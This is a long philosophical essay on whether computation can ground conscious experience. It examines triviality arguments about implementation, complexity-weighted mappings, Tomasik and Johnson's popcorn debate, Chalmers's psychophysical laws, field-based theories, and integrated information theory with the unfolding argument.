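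The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. By this measure, a program that contains the key and one that searches for it both score roughly 256 bits. This works well for studying algorithms, but it treats doubling the running time as equivalent to adding one bit of length, and nobody has given a reason why pain should follow that rule.

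Physics may contain even more extreme cases. In 2019 Adam Bouland, Bill Fefferman and Umesh Vazirani studied how hard it is to translate between the two sides of gauge-gravity duality. In the theory with gravity, the inside of a wormhole can keep growing for an enormously long time. Physicists think its volume corresponds, in the theory without gravity, to the number of steps needed to prepare a quantum state, which is extremely hard to work out from the state. Bouland and his colleagues argued that the translation must sometimes take exponentially long, unless gravity makes it possible to solve problems that are too hard for quantum computers. If they are right, a short rule could link two equivalent descriptions and still take exponentially long to run, so a mapping that is easy to apply to one description may be infeasible to apply to the other.

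### Measuring from a different description

A program's length depends on the variables it starts from. Let *K*_A be the length of the shortest program that finds a computation in description A, and *K*_B the length of the shortest one that finds it in description B. If a program of *t* bits translates B into A, then

*K*_B ≤ *K*_A + *t*

because one way to start from B is to translate first and then use the program for A. The same holds in the other direction.

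For the swap, the translation only has to compute whether two bits differ. If it takes ten bits each way, a mapping that is 1,000 bits shorter than its rival in one description is at least 980 bits shorter in the other, so the ranking is almost unchanged.

Aaronson makes a similar point about language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. In a language that has only these words, "all emeralds are green" becomes a complicated claim that mentions the date. But a speaker of that language can define "green" once and then reuse it. The definition adds a fixed length to a theory, so it matters less the longer the theory is.

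This answers the worry that every choice of variables produces a completely different ranking, but it doesn't help us choose between two descriptions when a short translation converts one into the other. If the pain computation has a short mapping from one description, it has a nearly equally short mapping from the other. The same is true of any rival computation that the second description suggests, so the brain implements both computations to a similar degree. That result is compatible with a theory that allows one brain to have several minds, but the ranking can't provide a single answer if a theory requires one.

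When the translation is long, the ranking separates the mappings, but their order depends on the starting point. Ten bits are enough to specify any of the 840 divisions of a three-bit system, but a typical division of a 300-bit system takes more than 10⁹² bits. A computation that appears only in such a division therefore has practically no weight when measured from the ordinary variables, but the same is true of the computations we care about when measured from that division.

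A computationalist can reply that the laws of nature are short in the ordinary variables and extremely long in nearly all the others, which is a good physical reason to start from the ordinary ones. But Stoica's shifted variables follow exactly the same laws, so this reason doesn't favor the ordinary variables over them. If we don't count the length of the laws, since we need them anyway to check the counterfactual condition, a program that finds last week's world in today's state needs little more than the number of seconds in a week, 604,800, which takes 20 bits. So a headache that ended a week ago still happens today, with about a millionth of the weight of a present one. If running time counts as well, its weight is far smaller, because the program must run the whole world backwards for a week. Either way, someone who started from the shifted variables would give the low weight to today's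 headaches instead.

### Mallah's filter

Mallah forbids bad mappings instead of giving them a low weight. One of the exceptions to his information rules shows how much depends on the starting variables.

Suppose an eight-by-eight board of lamps has exactly one lamp lit. It seems reasonable to say the board stores two numbers, the row and the column of the lit lamp. But both numbers depend on all 64 lamps, so Mallah's rules would normally exclude this reading. He allows it because swapping two columns never changes the row number and swapping two rows never changes the column number, so the two numbers reflect separate aspects of the board's structure.

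If the same lamps stand in a single line and we number them as if they formed a square, the exception does not apply. It applies again if the wiring treats them as a square, for example if each lamp affects only its neighbours in the imagined grid. This rule is promising because it depends on what the device does, whatever labels people give it. But it still needs a list of basic variables, in this case the lamps. The bits *a* and *b* pass Mallah's rules if they are on that list, and so do *s* and *a* if they are on it instead.

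A defender who filters or ranks the mappings keeps premises 1 and 5 but must reject premise 3 by adding a rule that chooses the starting variables. That rule would be part of the psychophysical law, which makes the law longer than one stated directly in physical quantities.

### What would a thousandth of a pain be?

Even if everyone agreed on the variables and the measure, it would still be strange if experience depended on the length of a program that nobody has written.

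The weight might measure the intensity of the experience. If so, and if one of two silicon copies of a brain stores its signals in a code that takes ten extra bits to describe, that copy feels a thousandth as much pain as the other, even though both cry out equally loudly. This case resembles Joe at the basketball game, so anyone who finds Joe's case absurd should reject this reading.

The weight could instead measure how likely someone is to find themselves having the experience. Mallah thinks a computational theory needs such weights. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and an observer's computation runs in each branch. A list of those computations is not enough to predict what an observer should expect to see, so a theory also has to give some of them more weight than others, in a way that matches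 the probabilities physicists measure.

Mallah suggests counting the independent implementations of each computation, or giving more weight to physically larger ones. He admits there is little basis for choosing, because all the implementations exist and no experiment can compare them. His weights need not follow description length, but they have a clear purpose, which matters if we stop excluding mappings altogether.

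### Accepting every mapping

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec accepts that any object encodes every possible simulation, a conclusion that most people use to refute Putnam. He argues that whether something encodes a simulation depends on how we decode it, and that there is no limit on decodings. He concludes that simulated people are real to themselves whether or not anyone decodes them, and that even the object is unnecessary because the simulations exist as mathematical possibilities without it.

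The novelist Greg Egan explores a similar idea in *Permutation City* (1994), in which a man called Paul Durham experiments on a computer copy of himself. The copy counts aloud while computers calculate the moments of his life out of order and in widely scattered places. The counting seems normal to him. Durham concludes that if the pieces of a life can be this scattered, random events all over the universe already contain them, and a mind can put itself together from this "dust" without a computer.

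The last step is doubtful. A computer can usually produce the tenth moment of a life before the ninth only if something has already worked out the first nine. So even the scrambled run depends on an orderly chain of causes, which the dust doesn't have. Anyone who accepts the counterfactual condition can reject that step, but someone who has given up the condition, perhaps because of Bishop's robots or Maudlin's water troughs, has no obvious reason to reject it.

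The main objection to accepting every mapping is that our experience is too orderly. Suppose someone sees only a screen of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white. The screen can show 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, different pictures. If every sequence of pictures occurs under some mapping and all of them count equally, then nearly every sequence that starts with a film of a kitchen continues with meaningless dots. The viewer should therefore expect the kitchen to vanish at once, but what we see stays orderly. Greg Egan himself has said that he knows of no purely logical refutation of the dust theory, but that the regularity of our universe is strong evidence against it.

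Weights would solve this. A kitchen that continues according to the same rules adds almost nothing to the length of the description, while a random picture adds about 10,000 bits, so the orderly future is overwhelmingly more likely under the 2⁻ᴷ rule. Moravec also appeals to simplicity to explain why our world keeps following its laws. But the explanation then depends entirely on the weights, which bring back the problem of choosing a starting description, this time without a physical world whose laws could guide the choice.

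Counting all the mappings equally also makes it impossible to cause or prevent pain. Taking an aspirin for a headache ends the pain under one mapping, but the same pain continues under others, including some that assign it to other objects. Everything then meets the equivalence criterion, so the criterion can't help anyone decide what to do.

In Tomasik's partial answer, which concerns decisions, three identical copies of a person run on computers, two in red rooms and one in a blue room, and none can see the colour. If the copies bet on red, two of the three win. Under some mapping, the same thoughts may also occur in the wall of a house. But a mapping that has fit the wall's molecules so far doesn't predict how they will move next, so the wall won't carry out the bet. This gives an agent a good reason to ignore the wall when making plans, but it doesn't show that nothing in the wall is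 in pain.

### Consciousness as a way of sorting things

Tomasik also rejects premise 5, because he thinks people decide what to call conscious, as they decide what to call a table. He imagines a program that takes a description of a physical system and outputs a list of emotions and a number for how good or bad they are. The program might be trained on examples, such as −50 for a minute of drowning and −400 for a minute of burning alive. Its numbers would come from the judgements of the people who trained it, not from the physics.

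He uses the comparison with tables to answer Putnam. Any large block of wood contains the shape of a table, since a carpenter could carve one out of it, but nobody concludes that tables have nothing to do with shape. We call something a table if it is natural to treat it as one, and we likewise say that something runs an algorithm if it is natural to treat it as running one. He argues that philosophers see a difference between the two cases only because they think consciousness is an extra property that is either there or not.

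Tomasik takes the same attitude to grain, the level of detail at which systems are compared. Functionalism becomes behaviourism at the coarsest level, where only inputs and outputs matter, and at the finest level, where every particle matters, it becomes the view that only a physically identical brain has the same mind. He thinks people can decide for themselves how much each level matters.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed this view with Tomasik and objected that it amounts to "pan-everythingism about everything" (Open Philanthropy, 2016). He argues that if electrons are slightly conscious because they slightly resemble brains, then everything is slightly everything else. Muehlhauser does not talk that way about other subjects, and does not extend his moral concern to electrons. His objection shows that Tomasik's conclusions about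 physics don't follow from denying premise 5, because someone else could deny it and draw a sharp line around animals with brains. It doesn't refute Tomasik's view, since he can agree that he is choosing where to place his concern.

### Johnson's popcorn

The best-known attack on Tomasik's position is Johnson's 2017 essay, titled *Against Functionalism* on the Qualia Research Institute's website. Johnson asks whether shaking a bag of popcorn tortures anyone, given that the kernels simulate torture only under some interpretations. He says a computationalist has no clear answer.

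Tomasik had written that there is "no objective meaning" to the computation a system implements, but elsewhere he had asked which kinds of computation matter most. Johnson argues that this question has no answer if the first statement is true. He adds that Tomasik's view cannot settle real disagreements. Tomasik thinks many animals suffer, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also holds a computational view of the mind, thinks they do not. Under that view, no further fact could show which of them is right. Johnson also thinks it is dangerous to claim both that suffering must be eliminated and that everyone may define it for themselves, since together these claims could justify almost anything.

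Jessica Taylor replied that a physical system contains a computation only if the system would have behaved differently had the computation's values been different. By this rule, the popcorn doesn't contain the program for a tortured mind, because the kernels would have bounced the same way whatever the program produced. The rule is hard to apply because a program's output is a mathematical fact, and nobody has a generally accepted theory of what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. Johnson answered that we could always choose a new interpretation to fit the changed values. This doesn't seem to answer Taylor, because her rule is about how the kernels move, and no interpretation changes that. Taylor also denied that a choice of interpretation leads to contradictions. Bag A can be worse than bag B under one interpretation and better under another, just as one object can be to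 the left of another for one person and to the right of it for someone facing them.

Manheim (2024) gives a complexity reply in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. He argues that, by the popcorn standard, even a list of whole numbers runs any program, since we can map the program's first step to 1, its second to 2, and so on. To write this mapping, which just lists the steps, someone must already have run the program elsewhere. Moravec accepted much the same observation as a discovery about minds, whereas Manheim treats it as proof that the standard is wrong.

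One reader objected that a mapping does nothing by itself. A brain is presumably conscious before anyone has written down how its states match a computation, so it is unclear why the popcorn would need a written mapping first. Manheim replied that nerve signals take a few milliseconds to reach his fingers, but that doesn't mean his fingers do the thinking. The reader has a point, because a mapping can exist mathematically even if nobody constructs it. Aaronson's version avoids this objection because it depends on how much work the mapping would do, not on who did it first. Manheim also claims that mapping every program to the whole numbers would require knowing which programs eventually stop, which no general method can determine. But Johnson's example needs only one finite run. Another reader said that excluding some interpretations doesn't provide a method for choosing among the rest, and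 Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong.

The popcorn example is a weaker objection to Tomasik than Johnson suggests. Tomasik can reply that almost nobody would find it natural to treat the bag of popcorn as a torture victim, and that there is no further fact about whether it is one. But he then can't say that someone who did treat it that way would be making a mistake.

### "Yes, and so what?"

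Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, also keeps the most liberal account of implementation. He grants that some mapping connects Hinckfuss's pail of water with whatever program the brain runs. But the pail has a mind only if Chalmers is right about computational sufficiency, and Schweizer thinks he is wrong. He points out that no simple condition of this kind makes rock into a tectonic plate or cells into a brain, and that it would be odd if minds were an exception.

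Schweizer wants the science of the mind to begin with what needs explaining, such as the fact that people talk, plan and play games by rules, while a pail of water does not. If we model a drinks machine as an automaton, the inputs must be real coins, the outputs must be real cans, and the states in between must match the steps that lead from coin to can. A computational theory of the brain would similarly have to predict both what a person says next and which neural state comes next. These demands belong to a particular scientific project, so someone studying a different question could describe the same brain in another way. A spring-driven clock is also a rough thermometer and a possible doorstop, and Schweizer thinks none of these descriptions is privileged. When critics say that the pail runs the brain's program too, he thinks a computational scientist can agree and deny that it matters.

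This is a strong reply for abilities such as speech. It explains why electrical engineers have never worried about Putnam's theorem, and it works without a perfect definition of implementation. However, accepting it means rejecting premise 1, because computation would help to explain minds but no longer determine which things have them.

Qualia are harder to fit into this scheme. In a footnote, Schweizer sets conscious experience aside and says his approach may not extend to it. He can dismiss the pail because it does nothing that calls for a psychological explanation, but a completely paralysed patient may also do nothing that calls for one and still be in pain. A neuroscientist could use his approach to build a detailed model of the patient's pain, but would need another way to find out that the patient was in pain and the pail was not.

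## Whether a separate law for qualia would do better

We could use a psychophysical law to determine whether the paralysed patient is in pain, and the law wouldn't have to be stated in terms of computation. If a law written directly in physical terms avoids the trouble with mappings and divisions, we have a good reason to drop premise 1.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) wants laws for qualia to specify which physical systems have experiences, which of their properties matter, and what the experiences are like. Such a law therefore needs conditions, experiences that go with those conditions, and variables for stating both. A law with all these parts could be that wherever the magnetic field is stronger than 2 units, there is a pain whose intensity equals the strength of the field. Nobody believes this law, which implies that hospital scanners cause severe pain,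 but it is complete. Most serious proposals are less complete. Lerchner's appeal to a system's "specific physical constitution", for example, doesn't specify which constitution goes with the taste of coffee.

### Computation, matter or identity

Chalmers's own proposal is a law about computation. He argues that we can coherently conceive of any physical process occurring without experience, so no physical theory implies that experience occurs. He would therefore add new basic laws, as physicists did in the nineteenth century when mechanics could not explain electromagnetism. These laws would supplement physics without changing its predictions.

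One of Chalmers's candidate laws is organisational invariance. Another, structural coherence, holds that the structure of an experience matches the structure of the information the brain makes available for speech and action. Colours, for instance, vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Chalmers thinks both principles are too high-level to be basic. As a basic law, he tentatively suggests that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. Information is physically present where a system has distinct states whose differences can be transmitted along a causal pathway. If this law is right, even a thermostat might have a very simple experience.

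This law still needs something like a theory of implementation. The number of distinct signals a wire carries depends on how the next component groups the voltages, as with Shagrir's three-range gate. Causal pathways also depend on how the system is described, as the swap and the controlled-NOT show.

A physical law would instead use quantities such as field strengths or the firing rates of neurons, with no mapping to an abstract machine. A law about neurons would still face a milder version of the grouping problem, because physics doesn't determine exactly when a cell that is partly silicon stops being a neuron. A law about fields or particles avoids this problem, but it has to explain why billions of tiny events in a brain add up to one headache, and why that headache doesn't merge with the headache of someone nearby.

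An identity theory adds no law. If pain is a certain physical state, as water is H₂O, no law is needed to connect the two. Hemmo and Shenker hold a view of this kind. Chalmers mentions a more speculative version, based on the observation that physics describes particles only by their relations to other things. In this version, experience may be what particles are in themselves.

An identity theorist must still say which property each experience is identical to. Chalmers points out that we couldn't derive those identities from the laws of physics, so we would have to accept them as basic, just as we would accept a law. The version that says experience is the inner nature of matter also fits badly with organisational invariance, because replacing neurons with silicon should then presumably change the experience. *Panpsychism and Organizational Invariantism* notes that Chalmers has shown sympathy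 for both views.

*Abandoning functionalism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a functionalist can escape the mapping problem if the relevant function could exist only in one physical medium, as some quantum theories of consciousness imply. That seems right, but such a theory is a physical law stated in functional terms, since a silicon copy without that medium would not count as conscious.

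### Could physics itself define computation?

The day after posting his eight questions in 2011, dfranke sorted the answers in *Three consistent positions for computationalists*. One reader had accepted that the fundamental laws of physics might define computation independently of what a computer is made of. If so, Premise 3 would be false, because a physical fact would determine which computations a system carries out.

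dfranke finds this position consistent but extremely implausible. The laws would have to treat an AND gate made from a transistor, a neuron or desert rocks as the same thing, and an OR gate as something different. He thinks a definition that does this in terms of particles and forces would be enormously long, which counts heavily against it.

He may be overestimating the length. Chalmers's definition of implementation fits into a paragraph because it requires only that a mapping exist and doesn't list any materials. It also doesn't need to distinguish AND from OR, which differ only in which state we call 1. But the definition leaves open how to divide a system into parts, so physics would also have to contain a preferred division, and no known law provides one.

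Another position on dfranke's list is that computation is already implicit in physics. Suppose the world works like a grid of cells, where each cell updates by checking its neighbours. Every update is then a step in a computation, and "consciousness is just computation" means the same as "consciousness is just physics". dfranke doesn't object to this, but points out that it gives up what most computationalists want, because any change to an object's physical structure changes the computation. A silicon copy of a brain would therefore be computing something else.

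One of his readers gave a reason for a more abstract law. Dozens of physically different causes, many of them inside the brain, can make someone hear the same high-pitched sound. The systems that share this quale must have something in common, and it might be a computation. This is a good reason for a law to ignore some physical details, but it doesn't show that the law can ignore everything except the computation.

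### When a magnetic field disappears

A physical law must also give the same result under equivalent descriptions. Theories that tie experience to the brain's electromagnetic field are a useful test case, because physicists know exactly how to translate between descriptions of a field.

Let **E** and **B** be the electric and magnetic fields at a point, and *E* and *B* their strengths, in units that make the speed of light *c* equal to 1. Suppose that *E* is 5, *B* is 3, and the fields are at right angles. Under the toy law about magnetism, there is a pain of intensity 3. Now suppose a second observer passes at 60 percent of the speed of light, moving at right angles to both fields. If the direction is right, this observer measures

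*E*′ = (5 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 4

*B*′ = (3 − 0.6 × 5)/0.8 = 0

so there is no magnetic field and no pain. According to relativity, neither observer is more truly at rest than the other. The toy law is about physics, but it makes pain depend on the description just as the equivalence criterion seems to.

Two combinations of the fields are the same for all observers. One is **E**·**B**, which is the product of the two strengths when the fields point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other is *E*² − *c*²*B*², which is 16 for both observers here (25 − 9 for the first and 16 − 0 for the second). Under a law that pain occurs wherever *E*² − *c*²*B*² is greater than 10, both observers agree that there is pain.

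But the equations for empty space have another symmetry. If we replace **E** with *c***B**, and *c***B** with −**E**, the new fields obey the same equations. Both combinations then change sign, so the 16 becomes −16 and the pain disappears again. If we exchange the fields only halfway, *E*² − *c*²*B*² becomes 2*c***E**·**B**, which is 0 in this example.

One quantity is unaffected by both the motion and the exchange:

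(*E*² − *c*²*B*²)² + 4*c*²(**E**·**B**)²

Here it is always 256. So a law can be invariant, but only by ignoring a lot of physics. This quantity is 0 both in a simple beam of light and where there is no field, so a law that used only its value at each point could not distinguish the two.

Gómez Emilsson, in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, argues that experience cannot be based on anything that depends on an observer's motion. He proposes basing it on the topology of fields, meaning features such as closed boundaries that survive stretching and bending. On this view, each moment of experience is a closed pocket in a field, which would explain why two people's experiences don't merge. Qualia Computing's *The View From My Topological Pocket* (2023) adds that such boundaries have physical effects, so natural selection could have made use of them. For example, solar flares release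 energy when magnetic field lines break and reconnect.

The proposal is broadly right, but some topology depends on the observer's motion. The first observer finds magnetic field lines where the second finds none, so a pocket made of magnetic field lines could exist for one and not the other. A boundary where *E*² − *c*²*B*² changes sign would be the same for both. It would also stay the same under a complete exchange of the two fields, though not a partial one. A law would still have to specify which of the many pockets in nature feel like anything, and what each one feels like.

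### What charged matter changes

Brains are full of charged particles, which removes some of these problems. An electric field pushes an electron that is at rest, but a magnetic field doesn't. If we swap the fields and leave the electrons alone, the equations no longer work. We can repair them by saying that electrons carry magnetic charge instead, but that only changes the names. "The field that pushes electrons at rest" refers to the same field whatever we call it, so we can use that phrase to specify the field in a law.

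Matter also supplies a standard of rest. A law could refer to the magnetic field as measured by an instrument that moves with the brain, and all observers could calculate its reading. Chalmers mentions a suggestion by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that consciousness goes with oscillations of about 40 cycles per second. Someone passing at 60 percent of the speed of light would count 32 per second, but the law can likewise specify a clock that travels with the brain. Even the toy law becomes invariant in this way if we add a few words. Gómez Emilsson's requirement therefore rules out less than it seems to, at least for creatures with brains. It is harder to meet for anyone who thinks that fields are conscious even where there is no matter.

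None of this helps with Stoica's shifted variables. If we calculate last week's fields from today's state, we also get last week's electrons, brains and clocks, with all the correct relations between them. A physical law therefore has to specify that the ordinary variables count and the shifted ones don't, as does any other law under which someone can have had a headache last week and have none today. Stoica similarly concluded that only one set of variables contains conscious observers.

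A computational law requires the same choice, plus rules for which mappings are acceptable. If it requires the right causal organisation, it also needs a division into parts. A law about the values of fields at points in space needs only the space and the fields. So a physical law leaves less to specify than a computational one, although it doesn't avoid premise 3.

### The argument from simplicity

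In a LessWrong post, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, Abram Demski considers whether this difference counts as evidence. He leans towards computationalism, but reconstructs an argument against it from a talk by the writer cube_flipper. "SI" stands for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from experience. It gives a weight to every program that could have produced the observations so far, and halves that weight for each extra bit of length, as Tomasik did with mappings. The argument has five premises.

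1. Solomonoff induction is a good standard for what we should believe.
2. To predict our observations, we need a model of the physical world, a "phenomenal bridge" that takes any region of space-time and gives the experience there, and a pointer to the region we occupy.
3. Bridges that go through computations are more complex than bridges that start directly from physics.
4. Physical bridges fit our experience at least as well.
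5. Our theory of consciousness should be our theory of the bridge.

If all five are true, we should prefer a physical theory of consciousness.

An earlier post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains why any learner needs a bridge. A robot's model of the world might contain floor tiles, while its sensors provide colours, and the robot can't test the model without a rule that connects the two. The bridge in Demski's version also specifies the experiences of other people and things.

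The way we build computers supports premise 3. To find a program's experiences, a bridge has to map electrical components to logic gates, gates to machine code, and machine code to the program through one or more programming languages. It also has to include the format in which computers store fractions. Computationalists think the number of layers makes no difference to the experience, but each layer makes the bridge longer and therefore less probable.

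Demski suspects that premise 3 is false. He has a strong intuition that a simple definition of implementation exists, which would cover all the layers at once. But he admits that nobody has found one, and that without a specific proposal he is "just flatly denying" the premise. A simple definition might also exist but be impossible to compute, which would make it infinitely complex under Solomonoff induction. He repeats Mahmoud Ghanem's remark that if there is no good definition of implementation, we shouldn't even be computationalists about computers.

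The argument from layers is weaker than it looks. Solomonoff induction starts from a person's own experience, which comes from a brain, and brains don't use programming languages. A bridge that only has to explain this evidence can stop at neurons or fields. The layers become necessary only when someone extends the bridge to a laptop, and the person's own experience contains no evidence about laptops. Short field equations also don't guarantee a short physical bridge, because the bridge has to pick out the field patterns that go with pain, nausea and the smell of coffee. Nobody has written down enough of either kind of bridge to compare their lengths.

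He has smaller doubts about the other premises. He prefers a standard of belief designed for reasoners with limited computing power, but thinks any sensible standard will favour simplicity. On premise 2, he notes that a bridge working at every location behaves like a law of physics, and that this assumes other people's experiences are real. He accepts premise 5, which rules out a theory that is physicalist about oneself and computationalist about everyone else.

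On premise 4, he describes a possible experiment in which someone changes the electromagnetic field in a person's brain without changing the brain's computations. cube_flipper would expect the experience to change, and Demski wouldn't. If the person reported no difference, a physicalist could answer that changing the field had also affected the person's ability to notice a change in experience. This repeats the dancing qualia argument and has the same weakness in its evidence.

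He adds that Solomonoff induction needs experiences encoded as bits, and that a computational bridge could swap 0 and 1 when it describes someone else, so that their red might be your green. Physical descriptions also contain arbitrary labels, as the exchange of **E** and **B** shows. A physical theory can claim that a certain field configuration is red wherever it occurs only because charged matter shows which field is which.

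### Replies from Demski's readers

One reader objected that a physical theory's bridge to experience would grow too. If someone in the distant future kept moving to new kinds of hardware, a physical theory would have to connect the same experiences to different physics each time, while a computational theory would need only one computation. Demski agreed with the intuition but replied that a physicalist would expect the experiences to change with each move, so the objection assumes the computationalist's prediction that they would stay the same.

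Another reader thought the comparison of lengths was misguided because a bridge belongs to our description of the world, not to the world itself. The reader also argued that a physical bridge contains the functional description anyway, because we would have to work out what physical states do in a person to find out which ones go with pain. This second argument is stronger, since we can learn which brain states are painful only from what people say and do. But a law need not include the method used to discover it. Astronomers used telescopes to discover how planets move, and telescopes are not part of the law of gravity.

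A third reader suggested that experience might follow necessarily from physics. The bridge would then add nothing to the length of the theory, just as the laws of chemistry add nothing to a complete physics. In that case, simplicity would be no reason to prefer either kind of bridge. Chalmers would deny that experience follows necessarily from physics, and the reader acknowledged having no proof that it does.

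Demski also thinks that pain involves wanting something to stop, which a pattern in a field doesn't obviously include. A reader replied that a toothache feels bad by itself, and that people who pinch themselves want the pain and still feel it. Someone else reported that pain changes almost beyond recognition when the aversion to it goes away. People who disagree about this will also disagree about which experience a law of pain should assign.

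### A theory that counts feedback

Integrated information theory (IIT) specifies conditions, experiences and variables more precisely than most proposals. Its supporters start from features that they think every experience has, such as unity, and derive requirements for physical systems. The units of a conscious system must affect one another in such a way that any cut through the system would disrupt those effects. Researchers measure this with a number, φ. They look for the cut that causes the least disruption per connection severed, and φ is the total disruption from that cut. The character of the experience depends on the whole pattern of effects, called a cause–effect structure. IIT identifies experience with this structure, so strictly it is an identity theory, but its supporters have to answer the same questions as supporters of a law.

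IIT doesn't require any particular material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sorts theories of consciousness by their level of description, points out that a silicon chip could have the same causal structure as a network of neurons, and under IIT it would then have the same consciousness. But IIT distinguishes between systems that carry out the same computation in different ways. If signals travel through a system in only one direction, a cut that blocks influence in the other direction changes nothing, so φ is 0. The two-gate circuit for parity is feed-forward in this way, but the running total isn't, because its switch's next position depends on its present one.

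In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a feedback network of four noisy parity units with a feed-forward chain. After two updates, both give each output with exactly the same probability for every input, yet φ is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and 0 for the chain. They also proved that a feed-forward network can match the outputs of any feedback network after any chosen number of steps.

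### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this kind of twin to argue against IIT and every other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. The twin is the original network unfolded in time, with a new copy of its units for each time step and connections only from one copy to the next. Unfolding one second of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, in millisecond steps, would take about 10¹⁴ units. Nobody will build a network that large, but the argument requires only that one be possible.

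The original and its twin give the same answers to every question, including questions about what they feel. Scientists rely on such answers to find out when people are conscious. If the answers are good evidence, the twin is as conscious as the original, and IIT is false. If they are not, scientists have no way to test IIT. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, trace the problem to the causal structure in these theories, which is not necessarily tied to any particular behaviour.

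Supporters of IIT accept that the twins behave alike but deny that this matters. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sums up their view as "being is not doing", and infers that an unconscious system could match any behaviour of a conscious one. Some of them add that each of us knows about our own experience without reporting it, so we can develop the theory on ourselves and people like us, then extend it to stranger systems.

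Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig reject this defence in the preprint *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument*. An unfolded twin would offer the same defence in the same words. If IIT is true, the twin would be wrong, but nothing it could say would reveal that. This doesn't make the human's knowledge worthless, since a dreamer who claims to be awake doesn't show that nobody is awake. But first-person knowledge can't tell us whether feedback is what matters, because nobody has experienced being both systems.

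Researchers can at least tell the twins apart. In the example from He and colleagues, recording one unit inside the system gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. These recordings show which system has the higher φ, but not that φ has anything to do with experience.

The unfolding argument also applies to theories other than the ones it targets. Block's giant lookup table gives the same replies as a person, so a computationalist who denies that it has a mind is also treating two systems as different when no conversation could tell them apart. The argument applies to all four grades of computational equivalence except sameness of outputs.

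### The same states without feedback

Unfolding preserves only the outputs, so a computationalist who cares about internal states can ignore it. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* gives a stronger example. Hanson and Walker built feed-forward systems that match systems with feedback state for state and are no larger. The only difference is which combination of bits stands for which state, and this alone changes φ from positive to 0. Hanson and Walker call the feed-forward versions zombies because they would work the same way without being conscious.

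For example, counters A and B are the same four-state automaton but have different values of φ. In counter A, influence between the switches goes only one way, so φ for the pair is 0. In counter B, it goes both ways, so every cut disrupts some of that influence and φ is positive.

A supporter of IIT can reply that the switches are real and that the two counters are wired differently. That is a reasonable answer to Hanson and Walker, but it brings back the problem of equivalent descriptions. Counter B can also be described as following counter A's rules, and φ is 0 under that description, so whether the device is integrated depends on how it is described.

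IIT's rule for choosing between descriptions is to prefer the one in which the system has the greatest effect on itself. If we apply this rule to every way of dividing the states into two bits, it selects the two switches for counter B. But counter A also has a division with counter B's organisation, so it gets the same φ. The difference between feedback and no feedback then disappears, and so does the reason for calling one of the counters a zombie. If we apply the rule only to physical switches, the difference returns, but only by assuming that switches are the real parts. IIT therefore needs an answer to premise 3 as much as Chalmers does.

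### Laws that explain nothing else

Herbert Feigl called laws that connect brain states with sensations "nomological danglers", because they would be left hanging outside the rest of science. J. J. C. Smart used this as an argument for the identity theory in 1959. Most laws of nature work with other laws to explain many things. The laws of electromagnetism, for example, explain light, magnets and chemistry, and we can check them in thousands of ways. A law that links a pattern of neural firing with the smell of coffee would explain only that smell.

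Chalmers answers that every fundamental theory takes something for granted, and that nobody complains that physics doesn't explain why there is matter. His comparison with electromagnetism is only partly convincing, because adding charge to their theories let physicists predict new events, such as radio waves. Chalmers's laws would predict no new physical events, because he thinks physics is already complete. He hopes that the laws will at least be few and simple. One general rule, such as structural coherence, would take much less for granted than a separate rule for every shade of red. But Chalmers admits that structure doesn't capture everything, since we can imagine two people with the same structure of colour experience whose reds and greens are swapped.

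Danglers are a problem for both computational and physical laws. An identity theory avoids them in principle, because if pain is a physical state, whatever explains the state explains the pain. But this helps in practice only if the identities follow a pattern, because a million unrelated identities would be no better than a million laws.

### Experience that comes apart from what people say

Suppose a computer perfectly simulates a whole brain, including its electromagnetic field, and the simulated person complains of a headache. If experience depends on real fields, the computer may feel nothing, or something unlike a headache, because the fields in its chips have very different shapes. In that case, something other than a headache causes the complaint. The same might be true of our own complaints, since the simulation reproduces every step that leads to them.

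The brain's field affects nearby neurons, so an identity theorist, who holds that the headache is the field, can reasonably say that the headache helps to cause the complaint. In the computer, numbers that represent a field cause it instead. Similar complaints can have different causes, as when a patient and an actor both groan. Someone who believes in a separate law can't give this answer, because under such a law the same physical events would have happened without the pain. Under Chalmers's version, the complaint is at least true in both cases, since the same organisation always brings the same experience. Under a physical law that distinguishes brains from their silicon copies, the complaint is true in one and false in the other, and the speaker couldn't tell whether their own complaint was true.

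### Results that nobody can check

Chalmers concedes that no experiment could test a psychophysical law conclusively, because nobody can observe another person's experience. He would judge such laws by their simplicity, their fit with other theories, and whether they match our own experience. These standards can rule out the toy law about magnetism, since people inside scanners don't report agony. They are much less useful for choosing between laws that make the same predictions about awake people who can describe their experience but different predictions about everything else.

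φ, the central number in IIT, is also hard to measure, even if everyone accepts the theory. In one of the four-unit networks that He and colleagues studied, an experimenter who recorded only three units could not rule out any value of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, however many single steps they observed. φ can also change suddenly. It is 1.13 bits when all four units have a certain reliability, but the slightest fall in one unit's reliability reduces it to 0.33 bits. If φ measures how conscious a system is, this is the kind of sudden loss that Chalmers thought no law of nature would allow. A supporter could reply that the experience stays nearly the same because the cause–effect structure hardly changes, but then φ would be a poor measure of how much experience there is, and the theory would need another.
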